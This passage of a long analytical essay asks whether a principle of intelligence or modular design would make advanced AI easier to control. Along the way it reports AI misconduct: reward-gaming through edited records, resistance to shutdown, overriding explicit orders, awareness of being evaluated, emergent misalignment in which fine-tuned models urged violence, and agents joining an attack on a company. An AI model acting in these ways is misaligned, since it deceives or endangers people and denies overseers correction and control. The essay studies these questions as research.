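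Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than with the real instructions, but still better than the psychological models did. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues instead of understanding the instructions. Another possible explanation is that the text still contained the earlier choices of people who had never seen the false order, so a good forecaster would give the order little weight. Either way, a model of someone reading and following instructions should have chosen J.

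Other critics say better predictions would not solve the main problem. Bowers and colleagues, in a reply called *Centaur*, argue that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, praise the data collection but object that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur could learn to reproduce that pattern if the data contained it. This objection is close to Kitcher's demand for stringency, because a model that could have fitted the opposite facts equally well does little to explain the real ones.

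Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory, and give an example of how it can help. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. Another AI model suggested a rule: pick the product with more positive ratings, and use the best expert to break ties. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the rule did not, and found that people sometimes sided with a better expert against the majority. They changed the rule to a weighted average of the two considerations. The new rule predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and was easy to understand. So a good predictor can show where an explanation is incomplete, even if it is not an explanation itself.

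### Knowing what would change

The philosopher James Woodward's 2003 account of explanation makes the critics' complaint more precise. On this account, people explain an outcome when they know how it would have differed if someone had intervened to change something else. For example, a driver can predict from the fuel gauge when a car will stop, but adding fuel will keep the car going and pushing up the needle will not. The intervention must also change one possible cause without separately changing others. A mechanic who fills the tank and repairs the engine on the same day has not learned which of them mattered.

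An explanation in this sense can be shallow. Doctors gave people aspirin for about seventy years before anyone found out how it worked. They knew it lowered fevers, which was enough to control a fever but not to design a drug without aspirin's side effects. A scaling law is similar. Developers can increase a model's size and watch the loss fall, so they know that loss depends on size, but they can't use the law to work out which change would remove one dangerous ability and leave the others intact.

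Woodward's test also separates correlation from causation in some of the evidence from inside neural networks. A researcher who finds that a direction in a model's activity is strong whenever the text mentions spiders has shown only that the direction tracks spiders, as a fuel gauge tracks fuel. Anthropic's researchers had better evidence, because replacing that direction with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer. But their swaps often failed on other questions, so people need to know where such a dependence holds before they rely on it.

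### A law without a lever

Even complete knowledge of how a system works does not guarantee that anyone can steer it. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave a precise condition for when an operator can. Suppose a machine has two dials, and the operator can turn only the first one. At every step, the first dial keeps its value plus whatever the operator adds, while the second doubles. In symbols, with x for the two readings and u for the operator's input,

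x(next) = Ax + Bu, where A = [[1,0],[0,2]] and B = [1,0]

If the second dial starts at 3, it will read 6, then 12, then 24. The operator can predict every reading but cannot affect any of them.

Kalman's condition uses the controllability matrix, which for two variables has the columns B and AB. B is the direction an input moves the dials immediately, and AB is the direction of that input's effect one step later. Here both are (1, 0), so the matrix is [[1,1],[0,0]]. Its rank, the number of independent directions it contains, is 1, but the operator needs a rank of 2 to reach every pair of readings.

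Now connect the dials, so that at every step the second one doubles and also adds the first dial's previous reading. A becomes [[1,0],[1,2]] and AB becomes (1, 1). The controllability matrix is then [[1,1],[0,1]], which has rank 2. Starting from readings of 0 and 3, the operator can bring both dials to 0 in two steps:

| | First dial | Second dial |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 |
| After an input of −12 | −12 | 6 |
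| After an input of +12 | 0 | 0 |

The link let the operator move the second dial, but she had to swing the first dial to −12 on the way. It also made the first dial harder to change by itself. Without the link, she could set the first dial to 5 without disturbing the second. With the link, if both dials start at 0 and she sets the first to 5, the second goes to 5, 15 and 35 over the next three steps. She can now reach any pair of readings, but she can hold both dials steady only when the second reading is the negative of the first.

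Kalman's condition also doesn't measure how large an input the operator needs. If the link passed on only a hundredth of the first dial's reading, the rank would still be 2, but she would need an input of −1,200 instead of −12. A low rank is sometimes harmless. If the second dial halved at each step instead of doubling, it would soon be close to 0 without any input from her.

The operator also needs to know the system's current state. The inputs −12 and +12 work only if the second dial starts at 3. If it starts at 4, they leave it at 4. If she can read only the first dial, she can't work out what the second one reads, however long she watches, because the second dial never affects the first. Her inputs can move the second dial, but she doesn't know which way or how far to move it. Kalman used the term observability for the ability to work out a system's state from its outputs. This is a separate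 condition from controllability, and correcting a fault depends on both.

### What does not carry over to AI

These equations are linear, so twice the input always has twice the effect, and the effect is the same whatever the dials read. Neural networks are non-linear, so the same change in wording may do nothing to one conversation and completely change another. Engineers often treat a non-linear system as roughly linear near one state, but their results may stop applying as the system moves away from that state. Non-linear systems also have conditions for control, but to use them someone has to be able to write down the system's equations and the states they want to reach.

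That is difficult for AI. Developers know every weight and can write down the whole calculation a network performs, but they have no agreed variable, like the reading on a dial, for "honest" or "about to do something dangerous". The calculation also changes whenever they retrain the network, and an agent's behaviour depends on the tools and people it deals with as well as on its weights. A developer therefore cannot use Kalman's rank to determine whether she can control a language model. The example shows only that knowing a system's law is not always enough to control it.

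The dials also behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation it was in. A developer who learns how such a model responds to an intervention during a test still needs a reason to think it will respond the same way in use.

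## Would a unifying principle make advanced AI easier to control?

Knowing the law that governs a system is not enough to control it. A principle of intelligence might still help, because engineers could use it to design an AI instead of training a network and then trying to find out what it had learned.

Researchers have argued for about a decade over whether the safest route is to build "principled" AI, which people design from an understood theory of reasoning. The alternative is "messy" AI, which comes from search or training and whose workings nobody designed. Today's leading language models are all messy. MIRI, a Berkeley non-profit, made the case for principled AI, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for making messy AI safe.

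### The case for principled AI

MIRI's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Things that look messy often have simple principles behind them that nobody has found yet. People who feel confused about such a thing can often resolve the confusion by working out what algorithm in their own heads would produce it.
2. Intelligence is one of these things. By studying how reasoning works, including their own, researchers can distil it into an idealised algorithm.
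3. A system built to approximate that algorithm acts for reasons its designers can follow, because they could go through the same steps themselves.
4. Designers who can follow a system's reasons can judge in advance how it will behave, even on tasks where nobody can check the results.
5. Nobody can give such an account of a system they do not understand, so confidence in it has no basis.

Minimax, a method of planning in games, is an algorithm of the kind MIRI has in mind. Suppose a player has two moves. The first would leave her with 3 or 9 points, depending on her opponent's reply, and the second would leave her with 5 or 6. A player using minimax assumes that her opponent will pick the reply that is worst for her, so she compares 3 with 5 and chooses the second move, which guarantees at least 5. Anyone who knows the rule can explain this choice and say what would change it, such as raising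 the 3 to a 7.

The example also shows how the argument can fail. A chess program cannot search to the end of the game, so it must estimate the value of the positions where its search stops. The strongest programs now use a trained neural network to do this. Engineers can explain how these estimates led to a move, but not why the network produced them. If an AI built on a unifying principle needed learned components like this one, its designers could only partly explain its decisions.

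The last premise also seems too strong, since doctors could rely on aspirin before anyone could explain how it worked. But they had already tried it for those uses, and MIRI is mainly worried about an AI that does things nobody has tried.

### The case for working with messy AI

Christiano agreed with MIRI that a search for capable systems could easily produce one with the wrong goals, and that patching each failure separately would not fix the underlying problem. But he thought the details of good reasoning might be as messy as biology, which has a few large organising ideas, such as evolution, and much that no simple rule covers. The history of AI supports him. Systems that learned their own rules have often done better than those built on researchers' idealised versions of how people do something.

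He also argued on practical grounds that safety researchers are unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else, because they are a small share of the field. If their safe system is much less capable than its rivals, other people will use the rivals. He therefore wanted a way to turn whatever method developers use into an equally powerful method for building aligned AI. For example, if developers train networks by rewarding a measure of competence, he wanted safety researchers to look for a measure of competence and alignment together, or a fundamental reason why none can work.

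People would have to oversee such a system, and Christiano suggested how to make this practical. They might spend a whole day checking a decision that took the AI one second, as long as they checked only a small, random fraction of its decisions. They could also use other AI systems they already trusted to help.

The hardest cases for this plan are tasks that people cannot score at all. A learner has good statistical guarantees only when new examples come from the same source as its training examples. When the new examples are recognisably different, many rules fit the old data equally well but disagree about the new. People do sometimes seem to reason well about such unfamiliar cases, as when astronomers draw conclusions about galaxies that nobody will visit. Christiano accepted that explaining how simple rules of reasoning can carry over in this way probably needs the kind of theoretical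 work MIRI was doing.

Neither programme has achieved its aim. MIRI announced in early 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Christiano helped develop training from human preferences, which became standard in making chatbots. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical ways to explain what trained networks do. The industry has largely used the methods he assumed would win, but this is not evidence that messy AI is easier to control, because nobody has built a principled AI of similar ability to compare it with.

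### A proposal from active inference

Friston and his colleagues have described in some detail how a principled AI might work. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, which they revised in August 2025, start from active inference, the account of action based on the free energy principle. Their plan has four main steps:

- The agent learns a model of the hidden causes of what it observes. Built-in "core knowledge" narrows the search. One such piece of knowledge is that objects cannot affect each other at a distance but agents can.
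- Its model consists of simple building blocks, chosen so that people can interpret them.
- The agent infers other people's models of the world from what they see and do, and asks them questions when it is unsure. Active inference treats preferences as expectations, so a model of what a person expects is also a model of what she wants.
- The agent acts so that people's experiences fit their own models.

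They define a person's well-being as ln P(*d*), where *d* is the data she has received and P is her own model. Harm is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so it equals her surprise. For an agent whose only concern is to prevent harm to one person, they propose choosing the course of action *a* that minimises

G = KL[P(H | *a*) ‖ P(H)] + E[−ln P(*o* | H)]

where H is the person's harm and *o* is what the agent will observe. (Every term also depends on the agent's past data, which this version leaves out.) P(H | *a*) is the harm the agent predicts, and P(H) is a preferred distribution that its designers set so that low harm is much likelier than high harm. They call the first part risk. The second, ambiguity, is large when the agent's observations would reveal little about how the person is doing.

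For example, suppose harm can only be low or high, and the designers set the preferred probabilities at 0.99 for low and 0.01 for high. An action with a 10% chance of high harm has a risk of 0.14, while one with a 50% chance has a risk of 1.61. If the two are equally ambiguous, the agent takes the safer one. If it cannot tell how the person would react to either action, asking her first may score better than taking either one.

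Da Costa and colleagues use this formula to sketch Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The formula serves as the law against harming people. A robot following it would learn to obey orders, because disobedience usually surprises people and so counts as harm. It would also learn to protect itself, because a destroyed robot cannot prevent harm.

No experiment supports any of this. Da Costa and colleagues describe the alignment part as conceptual, and say it needs agents that can represent other agents whose models differ from their own, a capability that "remains to be developed". As evidence that parts of the plan are practical, they cite AXIOM, a system that learned arcade games within 10,000 steps, using much less data and computing power than the usual methods. This supports the idea that an agent can learn a structured model of a simple world, but the games did not require the agent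 to infer anyone's wishes.

The definition of harm also has a serious problem. Suppose someone with a chronic illness assigns a probability of 0.95 to waking up in pain. A painful morning then has a surprise of 0.05 and a painless one a surprise of 3.0, so the formula would count a cure as harm. A defender can reply that the patient's model also contains preferences, under which painless mornings are likely. But then the agent has to work out which of her expectations are wishes and which are only forecasts, and her behavior may not show which are which. As with the woodlouse and the desert beetle, free energy provides a common notation for her wishes but does not determine what they are.

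The proposal could also make an AI harder to correct. A robot that protects itself to prevent harm has a reason to resist being switched off. Da Costa and colleagues point out that their agents would do what makes people better off even against explicit orders, and suggest limiting what the agents can do until they understand people well enough. They also accept that an agent with a good model of other minds could use it to manipulate people, and that even a benevolent agent might tell white lies. Such an agent would be easier to predict if its building blocks were as interpretable as Da Costa and colleagues hope, but they list interpretability as a separate design requirement, and it does not follow from minimising free energy.

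### If intelligence is simple and values are not

A principle of intelligence could make control harder. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both argued that an AI's capabilities are likely to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. In their view, something fairly simple explains why good reasoning works across so many subjects, so training can find it, and a system that learns it will improve at almost everything. They think human values have no similarly simple core.

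An AI can also learn from experience that its beliefs are false, but not that its goals are wrong. Suppose developers train a hospital AI to keep patients healthy, and it comes to care about good readings in their records instead. If it has a false belief about a drug, its predictions will fail and it can correct the belief. If it discovers that it can edit the records, doing so will achieve its goal, so it will have no failure to learn from. Greater intelligence would help it pursue that goal but wouldn't replace it with the one its developers intended.

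Yudkowsky and Soares supported this with the example of human evolution. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and their intelligence works far outside the conditions in which it evolved. Their concern for leaving descendants carried over much less well, since many people use contraception.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives a stronger version, in which general intelligence is a single property that a system either has or lacks. The essay compares it with the all-or-nothing property that lets a computer run any program, and with probability theory, whose rules follow from a few simple requirements on consistent reasoning. If general intelligence is like this, developers cannot remove an AI's ability to deceive without also removing its ability to invent. They would also learn little from early versions, because a system that has only just become general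 will still do most things with its older, specialised procedures. Safety methods that work on those procedures may fail once the system relies mainly on its general intelligence.

The analogies show that an ability can be all or nothing, but they don't show that intelligence is. Even a 1980s home computer has the first of these properties. The essay allows that a general mind might start out weak and rarely use its generality. That makes the theory hard to test, because gradual improvement in test scores would fit it as well as a sudden jump.

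The essay still treats strong interpretability methods, perhaps based on a theory of agents, as one of the few promising approaches. So whether a principle exists is a different question from whether anyone knows it, and the Substack note's claim that a "unifying-principle world" is more controllable conflates the two. Control would probably be hardest if a simple principle existed and a system learned it through training before any theorist discovered it, because developers would then have a system that improves at everything for reasons they do not understand.

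Even a known principle could be dangerous, since anyone could use it to build more capable systems. MIRI took this risk seriously enough to announce in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. If a principle makes systems both more capable and easier to understand, its effect on safety depends on which improvement people use first. Companies have a reason to start with capability because they can sell it.

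Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares have replied to both parts of their argument. In 2023, Quintin Pope objected to the comparison with evolution. Evolution could only adjust people's genes, and most of what each person learned died with them until culture began to preserve it, which helps explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. AI developers directly and continually adjust everything the network has learned, so they should not expect the same kind of jump. This weakens the analogy considerably, though the point about facts correcting beliefs but not goals does not depend on it.

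Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalises further than capability. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, almost anyone can tell that a bridge has collapsed, but few people can design a safe one. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text, before anyone trains them to behave well. If so, developers can direct the system towards the values it already represents instead of specifying them from scratch. Christiano's emphasis on limited aims supports a similar reply, since an assistant that tries to do what its user wants in the task at hand may not need a complete theory of human values.

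These replies are fairly persuasive about what a capable AI will know, but less so about what it will do, because a model that has learned what people consider evil can use that knowledge to do evil or avoid it.

### A narrow fault that spreads

Language models have shown something like this. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the end of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

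Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote sets of 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Models trained on the incorrect answers to any one subject became broadly misaligned, while models trained on the correct ones did not. For example, after training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers without showing it examples of them. Some of the resulting models wrote in their private reasoning that they had a "bad boy persona".

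To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 that had become most active and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Ten had a strong effect. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed much of their bad behaviour.

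They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers could teach it a separate bad habit for each subject, but strengthening a bad character it already knows may be a smaller change.

A toy example shows why this would both spread a fault and help to repair it. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers equals the strength of one shared feature, multiplied by 1 in programming, 0.8 in medicine and 0.5 in casual conversation. Training on insecure code raises the feature's strength from 0 to 1. The tendency then rises to 0.8 in medicine and 0.5 in conversation, even though no training example mentioned either. Returning the strength to 0 repairs all three. If training had instead strengthened a feature that affects only programming, the fault and any repair would both have been limited to programming. As with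 Kalman's linked dials, the same connection extends an operator's control and spreads disturbances.

The shared feature also gave early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the answers in a training set were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the model scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment became visible only at about 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. Thirty-five small training steps on secure code were enough to reduce the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so training on health advice may have suppressed the spread of misalignment without removing the original fault.

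Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they already knew what bad behaviour to look for, the behaviour was easy to produce, and the fine-tuning had changed little else.

### Is there one direction for misalignment?

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared a model's activity during misaligned and aligned answers, and took the average difference as a "misalignment direction". The directions from models fine-tuned on different subjects were very similar. If this similarity held in general, a developer could find the direction once and use it to repair many faults.

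In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment depends heavily on the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, they measured the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | Training sets that produced the two directions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
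| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

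If a developer tries to repair a network by removing one direction from its activity, she also removes a share *c*² of any other direction, where *c* is the similarity between the two. Removing Olmo's financial direction would therefore remove about 59% of its medical direction, while removing its insecure-code direction would remove less than 0.2%.

After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction increased it to 15.28%. The insecure-code direction must have had a different effect in that model, possibly suppressing some of the bad answers. The test covers only one model, but it shows that a repair that works on one fault can make a similar-looking fault much worse.

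Low similarity between two directions does not rule out a common cause. Each direction is an average difference between bad and good answers, so it includes everything that distinguishes them, such as whether they contain code. Suppose each direction contains 1 unit of the same bad-character feature and 5 units of something specific to its own training set. Their similarity would be 1/26, or about 0.04, even though they share the bad-character feature. A sparse autoencoder might find such a feature where a comparison of averages would miss it.

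Li and colleagues propose a different explanation, that misalignment spreads to whatever the model already represents as similar to its training examples. For each of 822 ordinary prompts, they used the original model's activity to measure how far the prompt was from the training examples, and then measured how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer was. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average correlation was −0.73, so more distant prompts tended to get less harmful answers. The same correlation was close to 0 in the original models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

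On four models, Li and colleagues compared this with telling the original model to be evil. The instruction made the answers more harmful on average, but their harmfulness had almost no consistent relationship with distance. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not just switch the model to an evil persona. That seems right, though a bad character could still be part of the mechanism if the model adopts it more readily for some prompts than for others. The harmfulness scores also come from another AI model, whose ratings had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings.

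Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can also misbehave in quite different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) often found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 training sets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. They left out test questions on the training set's subject, so they measured only behaviour that had spread beyond it. Wang and colleagues had seen a smaller version of these differences. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations to break the law but not factual errors, which other features controlled, so a developer who monitored only that feature would miss some of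 the misalignment.

### How well do the repairs last?

The evidence for quick repair has become weaker since 2025. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The first round of bad advice made the model misaligned, as in earlier work. About 40 good examples then seemed to repair it, and the second round of bad advice did not make it misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. They also found that a sudden change inside the network, which earlier researchers had linked to the start of misalignment, did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

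A repair can also pass the usual tests and fail elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports tests of GPT-4o after training on data mixtures that included some insecure code. The model gave more misaligned answers when the questions came with reminders of programming, such as a code template. Domingues and colleagues cite this work as evidence that some remedies hide misalignment instead of removing it. A developer who asked only the standard questions might therefore think she had fixed the model when she had only made the fault depend on the setting.

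Emergent misalignment is good evidence that a trained network can use the same internal structure in many subjects, and that people can sometimes find and change it, but it provides little support for a principle of intelligence. The ten features that Wang and colleagues found mostly concern toxic speech, sarcasm, fiction and harsh reviews. They affect what sort of character the model imitates, not how it reasons or plans. In experiments by Edward Turner and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues describe, a small model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and still wrote coherently 99% of the time, so its manner could change a great deal while its command of language stayed much the same. A model could have a shared feature for villainy and still rely on thousands of unrelated procedures for its abilities.

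## Would AI built from separable parts be easier to control?

Developers who cannot find clean parts inside a trained network could build a system from parts that are separate from the start. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in detail that very advanced AI could work this way. Because people build AI to perform tasks, he preferred to think of it as a growing collection of services, such as translating documents, designing spacecraft and criticising other designs, with no single agent in charge. He objected to the habit of imagining such an AI as a mind with goals of its own.

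### General intelligence as a set of services

One of Drexler's main examples is translation. A translator with a superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would produce better translations, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. If developers optimised it for quality and efficiency, it would use its knowledge only for translating. Gathering resources or preventing people from switching it off would waste computing power. Drexler concluded that a system can know a great deal about the world without having any goals for it.

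A collection of such services could be as general as any single AI, as long as it included a service that develops new ones. Drexler wanted to keep this development separate from use. A company that makes self-driving cars, for example, can collect data from the whole fleet, train a better driving program centrally, test it and then send it to every car, without any car redesigning itself. He thought AI research could become very fast in the same way, with some services inventing training methods and others testing them, while the finished products stayed fixed between updates.

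He gave several reasons why people would keep control of such a system:

- Developers can limit a component without understanding how it works inside. They can choose what information it receives, how much it retains and how much computing power it gets, and they can restart it from a saved state.
- They can test each component by itself, in many settings, before connecting it to anything else.
- Components can check one another. One might propose a plan, another might look for faults in it, and a third might predict which parts people would dislike. A client who doubts one adviser can ask its competitor.
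- People can keep the most important decisions. AI may have to control missile defences because people are too slow, but they have much longer to choose a strategy. American planners revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very fast response to an attack.

MIRI researchers worried that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replied that medical research consists of separate tasks, such as modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and treating patients. People such as doctors and regulators already oversee much of this work. AI could do or assist with each task without anyone giving a single system the goal of curing cancer.

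Drexler argues that an AI able to make excellent strategic decisions could instead offer people excellent options. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people's control is limited by which options they are given. He accepts that someone under time pressure might scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice". The system that wrote the list would then have most of the influence over the decision.

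The checks also depend on components failing in different ways. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, all three miss it 10% of the time, which is no better than using one reviewer.

Drexler thought some danger would remain even if AI were built as separate services. A collection of services that can build anything can build a general agent with open-ended goals, and he expected someone to do so unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that by the time people faced such an agent, they would already have advanced services to help with security. He also thought that connected services might start to behave like an agent, and that there was no sharp line between agents and other systems.

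### Thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier argued that powerful AI would not arrive as one system far ahead of everything else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. Yudkowsky asked how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail. This is close to asking whether intelligence has a principle, but both cared mainly about what the answer implied for the speed of progress.

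Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to repeatedly use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it can take over most industries. He thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart published a plan in 1962 for computer tools that would help people make better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Engelbart understood much of what was coming, but his team did not become radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason to expect a small team of AIs to be different.

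Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had improved only a small part of the work. If something accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better improves the team's performance by 2.5%. If it accounts for half, the same change improves performance by 25%, which is much more likely to lead to further improvements. Copying and pasting saves a writer some typing but does not help her think of a good argument. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would improve the part that matters most. Yudkowsky also doubted that having more minds could substitute for having better ones, since four chimpanzees do not equal one human.

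Hanson thought people had overtaken chimpanzees because they could save knowledge that used to die with each individual, and he asked what similar gain was still available. He also listed conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead. Two were that quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, and that competitors cannot learn much about each other's work.

Hanson's conclusion depends both on intelligence having many pieces and on knowledge spreading between competitors. Either condition can hold without the other. In 2017, researchers at Google published the design of the transformer, a large insight, but other developers adopted it, so it did not give Google a lasting lead. A company could also get far ahead through thousands of small improvements if it kept them all secret.

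Several companies now release models of similar ability within months of each other, which fits Hanson's expectations better than Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden takeover by one project. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once an AI can do most of the research on its own design, so the evidence to date does not refute it.

Even if no system leaps ahead, people may not stay in control. Hanson thought AIs would preserve the legal institutions that protect people, because the AIs would need them to keep the peace among themselves. Yudkowsky thought AIs could easily agree on new rules that left people out. They disagreed about how well AIs could coordinate, and showing that intelligence has many parts would not resolve that.

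### What developers built

Critics of Drexler's approach argue that integrated agents will outcompete services. The writer Gwern Branwen made a version of this argument in 2016, saying that an AI that acts by itself is worth more than one that waits for a person to approve each step, and that an AI also becomes more capable by learning to choose its own actions, including what to look up or work out next. Drexler mentioned a related criticism, that dividing an AI into many components would make it expensive to develop. He replied that developers were already building separate components for vision, speech and planning, and would combine these into structured systems rather than divide a single general system.

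Developers have since moved a long way towards general AI agents, as the critics expected. When Drexler wrote, companies mostly offered translation, speech recognition and image recognition as separate services. They then trained large language models that could translate, program, summarise and answer questions, and found that the same training improved performance on many tasks. More recently they have given these models tools and let them work for hours without supervision. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold still do some jobs better, but the leading products are general models that customers increasingly use as agents.

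Drexler was right about some of the structure around AI models. Developers usually train a model centrally, fix its weights, test it and run many copies. A product may use one model to plan a job, others to search or write code, and another to screen for dangerous requests.

However, many of these components are the same general model with different instructions. A "translator" made by telling a general model to translate can still write software, and may do so if it mistakes an instruction in a document for a command. Drexler's first kind of control, limiting what a component receives and what it can affect, still works, but his argument that the component would have nothing to do except translate is much weaker.

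### Checking a system by its parts

The best technical argument for building from parts is that people may be able to prove a property of the whole system without examining every combination of the parts' behaviours. Engineers do this by writing a contract for each component, which specifies what its surroundings must be like and how it must then behave. They check each component against its contract, then check that the contracts together imply the property they want. If they later replace a component with another that meets the same contract, they do not have to check the rest again.

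Suppose two AI agents buy supplies from a shared budget of 100. Their developer limits each agent to 60, tests them separately and finds that neither ever breaks its limit. Together they can still spend 120. If each agent instead keeps to a limit of 50, their total spending can't exceed 100. The developer can be sure of this without knowing how either agent decides what to buy.

Fixed limits can block spending that the budget would cover. If one agent needs 70 and the other only 20, the limit of 50 stops the first agent, even though the total is only 90. The developer could instead let each agent spend whatever remains in the shared account. But if both agents read the balance at the same moment, see 100 and spend 60 each, the total is 120 again. To prevent this, the account has to check the balance and take the money in one step that nothing can interrupt. Fixed limits also require the developer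 to know how many agents there are. If one of them can create a third with its own limit of 50, the total could reach 150.

Contracts are useful even when nobody understands the networks inside the components. Méloux and colleagues found that one network can have many incompatible explanations, but a payment system that blocks any purchase over the limit works without any of them. The developer only needs to control what crosses the boundary, which is easiest when the links between components are few and weak, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

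The method is much less helpful when nobody can measure the property at the boundary. A payment system can add up purchases, but it cannot detect whether an agent misled a supplier. A contract that forbids deceiving anyone is easy to write, but we would still have to understand or test the network to check it.

### When every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and depends on how its parts interact. A system can cause an accident even when every component does what its designers specified.

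One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief signal from sensors as the spacecraft's legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines while the lander was still well above the ground. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. The software met those requirements, so a more reliable copy would have failed in the same way.

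If the contract between the sensors and the software had mentioned false signals, someone checking the software would have found the fault. But to write that contract, the engineers first had to think of the interaction. Leveson therefore recommended starting with the accidents people want to prevent and working out what each part must do to prevent them. In the budget example, this means deriving each agent's limit from the total of 100, instead of choosing a limit for each agent that seems reasonable by itself.

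This is harder with AI agents because they can exchange messages in ordinary language, and their designers cannot list everything those messages might lead to.

### A patchwork of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. For example, one agent might divide a request for a financial report into tasks. A second would find news and company filings, a third would extract the figures, and a fourth would write code to analyse trends. The first would then combine the results into a report that no agent in the group could produce alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because a cheap specialist is often good enough, and customers would rather not pay for the most powerful model every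 time.

This is close to Drexler's picture but less reassuring. A company can test a powerful model it trains before release, but nobody may be responsible for testing a network that forms when different companies' agents start working together. The network could gain general ability gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for distributing work among the agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve tasks their members cannot solve alone, and stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily with one another.

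They also warn that a group can do harm that nobody could have predicted from tests of its members. Economists have found that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's investigation.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to deal with one another in controlled markets whose rules discourage such behaviour. Every agent would have a registered identity linked to a legal owner, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity rose suspiciously fast. They acknowledge that some of their other rules face serious difficulties:

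| Proposed rule | How it would work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
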